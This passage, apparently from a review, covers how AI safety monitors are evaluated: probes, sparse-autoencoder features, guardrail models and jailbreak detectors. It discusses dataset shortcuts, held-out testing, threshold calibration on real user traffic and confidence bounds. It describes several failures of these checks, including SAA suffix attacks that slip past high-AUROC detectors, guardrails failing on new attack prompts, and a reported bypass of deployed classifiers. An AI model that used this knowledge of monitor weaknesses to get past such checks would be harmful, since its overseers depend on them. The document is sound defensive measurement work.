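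They then tested whether a developer would benefit from adding these sparse probes to the candidates. For each dataset, they picked the candidate with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, once with the sparse probes included and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe had the highest validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including the sparse probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Including them also gave no meaningful average improvement when the training sets were smaller (2 to 1,024 examples) or the classes were unbalanced.

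When Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the labels, they did not choose by validation score, because the validation labels were corrupted too. They instead compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression, and the sparse probe did no better. Probes with 128 features did better than those with 16, which fits the economists' finding that predictive information tends to be spread over many variables.

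The researchers acknowledge a small data leak, because they used test results to choose the autoencoders and the number of features to keep. This should have favoured the sparse probes, so it doesn't weaken the negative result.

An earlier study found a small advantage for sparse probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such an advantage. When both methods used only the last token, the sparse probe won on 2.2% of datasets. It won on 19.6% when it could pool features from the whole prompt while the ordinary probe still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary candidates included an attention probe and validation determined whether each method used pooling or the last token.

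Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that probes based on sparse autoencoders outperformed ordinary probes when little computation was available when the monitor was used. If more was available, they recommended adding a prompt about the monitoring task before applying the probe, an approach that needed less training data and generalised well.

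Logistic regression also generalised better overall than sparse probes to unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on eight datasets whose test prompts they had altered or taken from a harder version of the task. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French.

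## Experiments that hold out whole datasets

Researchers often build a large collection of labelled prompts by combining many public datasets. A random split then puts part of every dataset in the training set and part in the test set. A monitor can score well by learning which dataset a prompt came from, since the dataset often predicts the label.

Suppose a collection consists of 1,000 harmful prompts, all one-line commands, and 1,000 harmless prompts, all emails with a subject line. A monitor that flags every prompt without a subject line will make no mistakes on a random held-out fifth of the collection. After deployment, it will miss every harmful email with a subject line and flag every harmless command.

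Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts, using one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset for each probe. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98%. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that the probes had not seen, recall was between 0% and 43%. One probe flagged 10% of the prompts in a new harmless dataset but none of those in HarmBench.

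To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used a language model to make harmful prompts harmless without changing their grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the language model also reworded the prompts, the flagged share fell to at most 17%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

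When asked directly whether the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench were harmful, the watched models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The probes did much worse, probably because each training class came from a single source, so phrasing predicted the training labels as well as harm did. Few developers would train a monitor on data with so little variety, so these results are closer to a worst case than to typical performance.

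### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation measures how a monitor performs on a source it has never seen. With K datasets, it works as follows:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the monitor from scratch on the other K − 1 datasets.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been set aside once.
5. Report the accuracy on each dataset, and pool all the scores to calculate an overall AUROC.

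A dataset with only harmful prompts gives a recall but no false-positive rate, and one with only harmless prompts gives the reverse.

Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, applied this procedure in *When Benchmarks Lie* to 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email). Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, of which six contain only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones. A monitor that always guessed the more common label in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time.

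The main monitor was a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the share of harmful–harmless pairs that it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of the increase may be due to differences in scale between classifiers, because the pooled figure compares scores from 17 that were trained separately.

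Fomin found similar or larger gaps for three other models. When whole datasets were held out, AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The Llama probe ranked second of the four on this test, although it ranked last under cross-validation.

The table covers the six datasets that have an official test set. It gives the Llama probe's accuracy on each test set after training on prompts from the same source, and its accuracy when the whole dataset is held out of training. The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

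| Dataset | Share harmful | Same source in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
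| Deepset (overridden instructions) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The largest drop, 25 points, was on a dataset in which half the prompts are harmful. Knowing that a prompt came from this dataset gives no clue to its label, so the probe must also have learned patterns that predict harm only within it. Across five datasets that contain both labels, the average gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy was 12.5 points. Avoiding single-label datasets is therefore not enough to solve the problem.

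Results on the other datasets were just as uneven, so a monitor's average over datasets is a poor guide to how it will do on a new one. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, but only 43% of the requests in HarmBench. The same method on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

### Dataset shortcuts

To check how much activations reveal about a prompt's source, Fomin trained a classifier to predict which dataset it came from. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the Llama activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time.

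This shows that a monitor could use the source, but not that it does. For more direct evidence, Fomin measured how each sparse feature's weight changed when one dataset was missing from the training data:

retention = the lowest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, 0.2 when one particular dataset is left out and about 1.9 when any other is left out, its retention is 0.1 (0.2 divided by 2.0). Nearly all of its apparent value depends on that one dataset. Fomin classed features with a retention of at most 0.5 as shortcuts. Shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama and 44% for Gemma. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama figure from 14% to 56%.

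A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all of the collection's attempts to extract a password. A feature that recognised such attempts would lose most of its weight without Mosscap. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

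Replacing ordinary activations with sparse features gave mixed results. With whole datasets held out, a probe on sparse features had an AUROC of 0.838 for Llama, compared with 0.912 for the ordinary probe. For Gemma, the sparse probe was more accurate, at 76.2% compared with 68.3%. Kantamneni and colleagues' negative result for sparse probes may therefore not hold for every model.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

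Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

- Training the monitor so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset from its internal features raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.4 points, but the effect on individual datasets was unstable.
- Two ways of giving small datasets more weight lowered it by 1.0 and 0.5 points.
- Balancing the categories of attack lowered it by 0.8 points.
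- Balancing harmful and harmless prompts made almost no difference.
- Deleting the 22 shortcut features from the Gemma probe raised it by 0.7 points.
- Removing the 16 directions in activation space that best predicted the dataset lowered it by 1.75 points.

Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry some information about harm. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised recall by 21 points on one set of email attacks and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Fomin didn't tune the remedies exhaustively, and better-tuned versions might help more.

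Stronger shrinkage seems unlikely to help much, since the problem here is a difference between populations. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from a detector built for the company Quickium. Training on more varied datasets raised F1, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of alarms that are genuine, from 0.46 to 0.87 on a held-out dataset. A stronger penalty on the weights and another form of regularisation together added only about 0.05 with the same data.

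### Guardrail models on new prompts

Many developers download a guardrail model, a classifier that another organisation has trained to screen prompts, instead of training their own monitor. They often can't tell whether a model's training data included the public prompts they use to compare candidates.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts (91.0%) but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, with 56.2% on the public prompts and 49.7% on the new ones.

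These gaps are hard to compare because about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guardrail that rarely flags anything will do worse on the new set even if it is no worse at recognising harm. The recall columns below, estimated from Young's published accuracies, remove most of this effect. The estimates assume that each guardrail handled the ten new harmless prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts overall.

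| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new | Harmless prompts misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% | 12% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% | 34% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% | 3% |

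The drop for the three strongest guardrails is real and large. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy but only about three points of recall, so nearly all of its drop in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts.

Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice where new attacks are likely. But a small gap between scores on familiar and new prompts is a poor reason to choose a guardrail, since one that guessed at random would have no gap. Granite-Guardian also misclassified a third of harmless prompts, and a guardrail that flagged every prompt would score 93% on the new set.

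The cause of the drop is uncertain. Young suspects that some guardrails had public test prompts in their training data, but says the evidence can't prove it. The new prompts were also designed to be harder, presenting attacks as ordinary professional requests. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. A guardrail trained with a narrower definition of harm might reasonably let that through. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety datasets cover different fragments of risk and use inconsistent categories, so a monitor can fail on a new dataset partly because the dataset's labels follow different rules.

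The same doubt applies to the most extreme result, from Neves and colleagues. A detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on their own set of 50 prompts, which overlaps with public data. On 200 prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, it caught none of the harmful requests, so its F1 was 0.000. They describe the JailbreakBench prompts as unseen by every classifier they compared.

Neves and colleagues interpret this as memorisation. However, the detector was built to find prompt injections, and the harmful half of JailbreakBench consists mostly of plain requests for harmful content. Fomin tested a detector of the same name and version and found that it caught 100% of attempts to extract a password, 74% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests. The zero may therefore mainly show that the detector was used for the wrong task. Its AUROC on the 200 prompts was 0.600,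 so its scores still separated harmful from benign prompts slightly better than chance.

GuardNet's F1 fell from 0.92 on the 50 prompts to 0.71 on the 200. Half of the 200 are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67.

### Near-copies and related datasets

A less drastic safeguard than holding out whole datasets is to keep near-copies of a prompt on the same side of the split, as Alfano and colleagues did with related conversations. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, describe a procedure for this in an evaluation of their own company's detector:

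1. Cut each prompt into all its overlapping sequences of five characters.
2. Estimate how similar two prompts are by dividing the number of sequences they share by the number that appear in either.
3. Put two prompts in the same group if this similarity is at least about 0.8. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go together.
4. Assign whole groups to cross-validation folds, keeping the share of harmful prompts similar in each fold.
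5. Compare the result with ordinary cross-validation. The difference estimates how much near-copies had inflated the score.

"Open the safe" and "open the safes" share nine of ten sequences, a similarity of 0.9, so the procedure keeps them together. "Open the safe" and "unlock the strongbox" have a similarity of only 0.09, so they can end up on opposite sides of the split. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that the procedure misses paraphrases and translations. They use it only as a check and take their main results from ordinary cross-validation.

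Grouping also leaves each dataset's style in both the training and test data, so a monitor can still learn to recognise the source. Goehausen and Sousa describe a separate check that can catch one simple shortcut, relying on prompt length. They calculate the correlation between a detector's scores and prompt length, overall and for each dataset, and treat a correlation above 0.3 in either direction as a warning.

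Holding out a whole dataset doesn't guarantee that its prompts are new either. Fomin found that 10.5% of the collection was exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. When one dataset is held out, the copies in other datasets stay in the training data, so the results on harmless prompts are probably slightly too good.

Datasets can also be related without sharing any prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, and when Fomin held out one at a time, the probe caught 71% of these requests. When the probe was trained without either dataset, it caught only 45%. A developer who expects an unfamiliar type of attack should therefore hold out all datasets of the same type together.

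Even that test uses old, public prompts, many of which the probed language models had probably seen in training. None of the prompts came from the people who will use the developer's product. Fomin also warns that the method measures a fixed difference between datasets and doesn't show how well a monitor would work against attackers who adapt to it.

### Choosing a monitor by its leave-one-out scores

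Picking the monitor that does best on held-out datasets seems a natural next step. Researchers in domain generalisation, who train models to work on kinds of data missing from training, tested this idea years earlier, mostly on images. One domain might be photographs, and another might be sketches or cartoons of the same objects.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three ways of choosing among 20 hyperparameter settings. Each picks the setting with the best accuracy, but on different data: a validation set pooled from all the training domains, training domains left out one at a time, or data from the test domain. The third option isn't available in practice, but it indicates how much a better choice of setting could improve accuracy.

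For ordinary training, the chosen models averaged 67.0% accuracy on the test domains with pooled validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out, and 68.9% with test-domain data. Most of the difference between the first two comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label changes across domains. Without that dataset, pooled validation averages 69.5% and leave-one-domain-out 68.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't conclude that pooled validation is the right method, because each method relies on an assumption that the developer can't test in advance. Pooled validation assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains, while leave-one-domain-out assumes that the old and new domains all come from one larger population.

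If that second assumption holds for monitors, the sample size is the number of datasets. Fomin treats the 105,000 prompts as the sample and reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the Llama probe's AUROC. But the probe's accuracy varied across the 17 datasets with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If the datasets were a random sample, the standard error of the average accuracy would be about 4 points. That is a lot of noise for choosing between two similar monitors, although comparing them on the same datasets would cancel some of it.

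*OoD-Bench* (2021) notes that holding out whole domains takes a lot of computation when there are many domains and leaves too little training data when there are few. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which studied unfamiliar combinations of familiar attributes, found that ordinary validation data was usually better for choosing a model.

The most careful recent test had a similar result. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) used two image benchmarks to design a selection rule. The rule shortlists the best 16 of 64 configurations by pooled validation, then picks the one with the highest average leave-one-domain-out accuracy after subtracting the standard deviation across domains. Zaveri fixed the rule before trying it on two other benchmarks with 14 test domains. The rule beat pooled validation by 0.1 percentage points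 on average (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0), but did better on only five domains and worse on nine. Its chosen configuration had a better leave-one-domain-out score than pooled validation's choice in all 14 cases, but this didn't reliably lead to higher accuracy on the new domain.

These findings may not transfer to monitors. The image models were far from perfect on pooled validation data, so those scores could still distinguish good settings from bad ones. Fomin's cross-validation scores were all between 0.996 and 0.999, too close together to help much in choosing a setting. With whole datasets held out, the Llama probe's average accuracy ranged from 72% to 82% depending on the layer and token it read. On BIPIA, which consists mostly of prompt injections in emails, code and tables, it ranged from 7% to 63%. These differences are probably large enough to act on, even with only 17 datasets.

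Once a developer uses the held-out results to choose a monitor, however, the held-out datasets become validation data, and the winner's curse applies. Fomin chose the layer and token position for the other models by their leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so the reported results for those models may be slightly too high. An unbiased estimate requires a second level of holding out. The developer sets one dataset aside, runs the whole leave-one-out comparison on the other 16, tests the winner on the excluded dataset, and repeats this for all 17. That takes 272 training runs for each candidate, plus 17 to refit the winners, which is feasible for a linear probe but often takes too much compute for a fine-tuned classifier. Reserving several datasets from the start and using them only once takes less compute. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends more than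 one test domain for a related reason, which is that tuning a model to several at once is harder.

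## False-alarm rates on real user traffic

Tests on held-out datasets mostly show whether a monitor detects unfamiliar attacks. Harmless prompts can be unfamiliar too, and because nearly all traffic is harmless, a modest rise in the scores the monitor gives them can multiply the number of false alarms. The size of the increase in false alarms depends partly on the data the developer used to set the threshold.

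### Setting a threshold from harmless prompts

To aim for a false-positive rate of α, the developer scores a set C of harmless prompts, called the calibration set, and places the threshold τ at a quantile of those scores:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C }

Here s(x) is the monitor's score for prompt x. With 200 harmless prompts and α = 5%, the developer can use the tenth-highest score as the threshold.

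If a new harmless prompt comes from the same population as those 200, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 201 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 10/201, just under 5%, regardless of how good the monitor is.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Across sets of 200, the long-run false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If the new prompts come from a different population, the guarantee no longer applies.

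### From curated prompts to real users

In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues at the University at Albany measured how much the false-alarm rate can change. They tested five detectors on prompts to four open-weight language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts included twelve families of jailbreaks, such as adversarial suffixes, translation into Zulu, persuasive rewording and prompts refined by another language model.

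The main detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect checks the hidden states for signs of refusal, and a linear probe uses activations from one layer. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable the text is.

The researchers set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot. The table shows the false-positive rates on ToxicChat.

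| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

A developer using MTK would have planned for 50,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts but got between 116,000 and 272,000. Chance variation from using only 200 calibration prompts doesn't explain the difference. Tehabsim and colleagues would expect a sample that small to produce a rate above about 9% no more than one time in twenty, and most of the results exceed that limit even after a correction for the number of comparisons.

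The detectors gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so calibrating on Dolly set the threshold too low. For MTK and the linear probe, Dolly also supplied some of the harmless reference prompts, so these detectors already had examples of its style. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the false positives either, because when the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was lower than with Dolly.

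Results were similar on WildChat, a second collection of real conversations. The Dolly thresholds gave false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but recall fell sharply. MTK's average recall across the twelve families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2, and the linear probe's recall dropped from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. Much of the apparent recall had come from a threshold that also flagged a large share of harmless prompts.

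A detector's false-positive rate can depend heavily on the choice of harmless data. One version of *SALLIE*, which detects jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images, used a threshold that allowed at most 0.1% false positives in validation. *SALLIE* (2026) reports a 6% rate for that version on test text, with most of the false positives coming from two sources of harmless prompts.

Calibration data can also be too difficult. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports results for the prompt-injection detector protectai-v2, with thresholds set at 1% false positives on several sources. The detector missed 14% of the jailbreaks when the threshold was set on harmless prompts from the target jailbreak dataset, but 95% when it was set on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain suspicious wording. The NotInject prompts had high scores, which raised the threshold. The Iris Cyber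 Probe's frozen threshold was also too high, flagging far fewer ordinary coding sessions than its 5% target.

### High AUROC, almost no recall

Even with the right calibration data, a monitor can rank attacks well and still miss nearly all of them. The clearest example is SAA, a family of attacks that puts a harmful request in a template and adds a suffix. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but a recall of 0.002 at the nominal 5% false-positive rate.

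This can happen when an attack family's scores are bunched just below the threshold. If each SAA prompt scored higher than 91% to 93% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be about 0.92, but a threshold set above 95% of harmless scores would catch no SAA prompts. If harmful and harmless scores instead followed normal distributions of equal width, the same AUROC would give a recall of about 63% at that threshold.

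SAA scores were bunched this way on Llama-2, where MTK's recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The original SAA prompts nearly all contain the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built another set with 850 different requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these, and 96.9% when the researchers removed the suffixes.

The table compares all five detectors on Llama-3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts. AUROC and the first two recall columns are averages over the twelve families.

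| Detector | AUROC | Recall, 5% target | Recall, 1% target | SAA recall, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% | 100% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

MTK has the highest AUROC and is the best choice at a 5% false-alarm target, but at 1% the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK. The detector with the highest AUROC also had the highest average recall for three of the four language models at the 5% target, but for only one at the 1% target. Tehabsim and colleagues caution against reading their results as a general ranking because they had to adapt some of the detectors.

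On average, windowed perplexity is barely better than guessing, but it caught every SAA prompt on Llama-3, while the other detectors missed almost all of them. A developer who compared only averages would discard the one detector that works on these prompts.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found a similar conflict between macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, and detection at a low false-positive rate. On a mix of HarmBench requests and ordinary instructions, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model had the highest macro-F1, at 0.753, and a RoBERTa model combined with hand-written rules scored 0.750. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the RoBERTa combination caught 46% of the attacks, while DeBERTa caught 34%.

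Chi and colleagues selected their unemployment models by quantile loss because they wanted to forecast extreme months. A developer should likewise select monitors by the errors that matter in use. If the false-positive rate is limited to 1%, the developer should compare the monitors' recall at that rate, separately for each attack family.

Recall at a strict threshold is a noisier measure than AUROC, because AUROC uses every harmless prompt while the threshold depends on the few that score highest. In the SAA results on Llama-2, a two-point shift in the false-positive rate changed recall from poor to perfect. Partial AUROC, which Alfano and colleagues used to compare probes, is a reasonable compromise because it averages recall over a range of low false-positive rates.

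### Reference prompts and random seeds

MTK's results also depend on which reference prompts it uses. At each layer, it orders the references by their distance from the new prompt and finds the average rank of the k nearest harmless ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)/k

Here m_j is the number of malicious references closer to the prompt than the j-th nearest harmless one. Suppose k = 3 and the nearest references are, in order, harmless, malicious, harmless, harmless. The harmless ones rank first, third and fourth, so r is 2.67. MTK calculates r at many layers and flags prompts whose sequence of values is unusual for a harmless prompt.

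Adding references that resemble an attack should change these ranks. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with SAA-style prompts that were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold to a 5% target each time and averaged the results over three reference sets.

| Language model | SAA recall, control | SAA recall, SAA-style | Other families, control | Other families, SAA-style |
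|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references fixed the SAA problem but lowered average recall on the other eleven families by six or seven points. On Llama-2, there was no such drop relative to the control. On Mistral, the new references slightly lowered SAA recall and removed most of the recall on the other families. A developer who responds to a missed attack by adding examples of it should therefore retest all the other families.

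Accidental errors in the reference data can also affect results. The pool of malicious prompts contained three formatting errors, and MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama-2 tended to be higher when the reference set contained more of these errors (a rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws).

MTK's published code fixes a random seed for each language model. The seed determines the reference prompts, the sample of attacks and the random parts of the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the code with about 50 seeds per model. The published seed ranked second by average AUROC for Llama-2 and first for the other three models. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the published seeds were chosen.

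MTK's results with the published seeds are close to its best, so a developer who draws new reference prompts should expect worse performance. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt with the published seed, but its median recall across seeds was 30%. Recall ranged from 0% to 100% even when the researchers changed only the reference prompts.

### What small samples can establish

Strict false-positive targets require large calibration sets. If a developer has 200 harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the highest score, the expected false-positive rate is 1/201, or about 0.5%. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 prompts, and even then the threshold depends on a single score. To keep the standard deviation of the resulting rate to about a tenth of its value, the developer needs roughly 100 calibration prompts above the threshold. For a 0.1% target, that means about 100,000 harmless prompts.

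Checking the rate afterwards is just as demanding. Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent harmless prompts. The highest false-positive rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the value u for which a clean run has a 5% chance:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The developer needs about 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

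Akinrele and Gowda's main test set has 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.5%. The recall they report at a 1% false-alarm rate is therefore recall with no false alarms. Zero false alarms on 40 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. Their other test sets have between 339 and 1,993 harmless prompts.

The Albany results at the 1% target are similarly limited. On Llama-3, MTK flagged three of 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts, or 0.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.7%, so the test can't show whether MTK met its target.

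Recall has the same problem when harmful examples are scarce. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used GPT-4o mini as a monitor, and it flagged 41 of 49 adversarial prompts. The observed recall is 83.7%, but the lower confidence bound is only 71%. The usual calculation for small samples is the Wilson interval:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

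The monitor's observed recall was 83.7% on 49 positive examples, which gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 71% to 91%. Another monitor with an observed recall of 75% or 90% could easily be equally good.

Collecting more harmful examples from real traffic is slow. By the formula for clean runs, a monitor has to catch about 300 harmful conversations without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, finding that many means labeling a random sample of about three million. Developers usually write or buy attacks instead, but the bound then applies only to attacks produced in the same way. The bound also assumes independent cases, so 500 SAA prompts built around one request provide much less information than 500 independent prompts.

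### False alarms in deployed systems

Once a monitor is in use, the developer seldom knows which conversations are harmful but can always count alarms. If a share h of the traffic is harmful, then

alarm rate = h × recall + (1 − h) × false-positive rate

When the share of harmful conversations, h, is one in 10,000, they add at most 0.01 percentage points to the alarm rate. The alarm rate therefore closely approximates the false-positive rate, unless the target false-positive rate is also close to 0.01%.

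Anthropic's figures suggest that calibration on real conversations can work well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three systems with classifier thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's traffic, they refused 0.036% to 0.073% of queries. The final system would have refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial that scored real traffic without blocking anything. An earlier version had refused 0.38%. These systems covered only weapons of mass destruction, which few users ask about.

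A broader monitor raises many more alarms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. These classifiers redirect flagged requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A rate per session isn't comparable with a rate per query. If every session has 20 queries, each with an independent 0.25% chance of raising an alarm, nearly 5% of sessions will have at least one alarm.

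The average also hides large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked more than a third of the questions. If a monitor flags 40% of harmless science questions and 0.1% of other harmless prompts, and science makes up 2% of traffic, the overall false-positive rate is 0.9%. If science's share doubles to 4%, the rate rises to 1.7%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

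Most of these false alarms were intentional. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced biology-related redirections by about 85% in its tests.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, false alarms became more common. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but gives no rate.

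Anthropic deliberately overblocks some requests as what it calls a safety margin, which complicates the definition of a false positive. Its description of the cyber safeguards lists debugging and log analysis as benign, so blocking them is a false positive. It puts scanning public systems in a "low-risk dual use" category and blocks a large share of those requests as a precaution. A developer who counts those requests as harmless will report a much higher false-positive rate for the same classifier than one who does not.

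Other published figures are less detailed. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that a separate restriction, on using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. OpenAI warns in *Cyber Safety* that its systems may mistake legitimate security work for misuse and send it to a weaker model, and expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

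A developer can also watch for changes in the scores. Leong measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the most recent 100 scores and a fixed reference sample, and raised an alarm when it became too large. In tests, this detected 87% of artificial shifts, after about 40 prompts on average. The developer has to calibrate this alarm too, because its false alarms increased 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic unless Leong recalibrated it on representative data. The alarm also can't distinguish a change in what harmless users ask from an increase in attacks, since either can shift the scores.

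## Theory and economic evidence: when the data respond to the chosen model

How a developer should respond to a change in a monitor's traffic depends on what caused the change. In the simplest case, the new traffic comes from a different but fixed population. For example, a developer who chose a monitor using curated instructions and then deployed it to the public can sample real traffic and choose again. The new sample is a fair basis for that choice because users would have sent the same messages whichever monitor was running.

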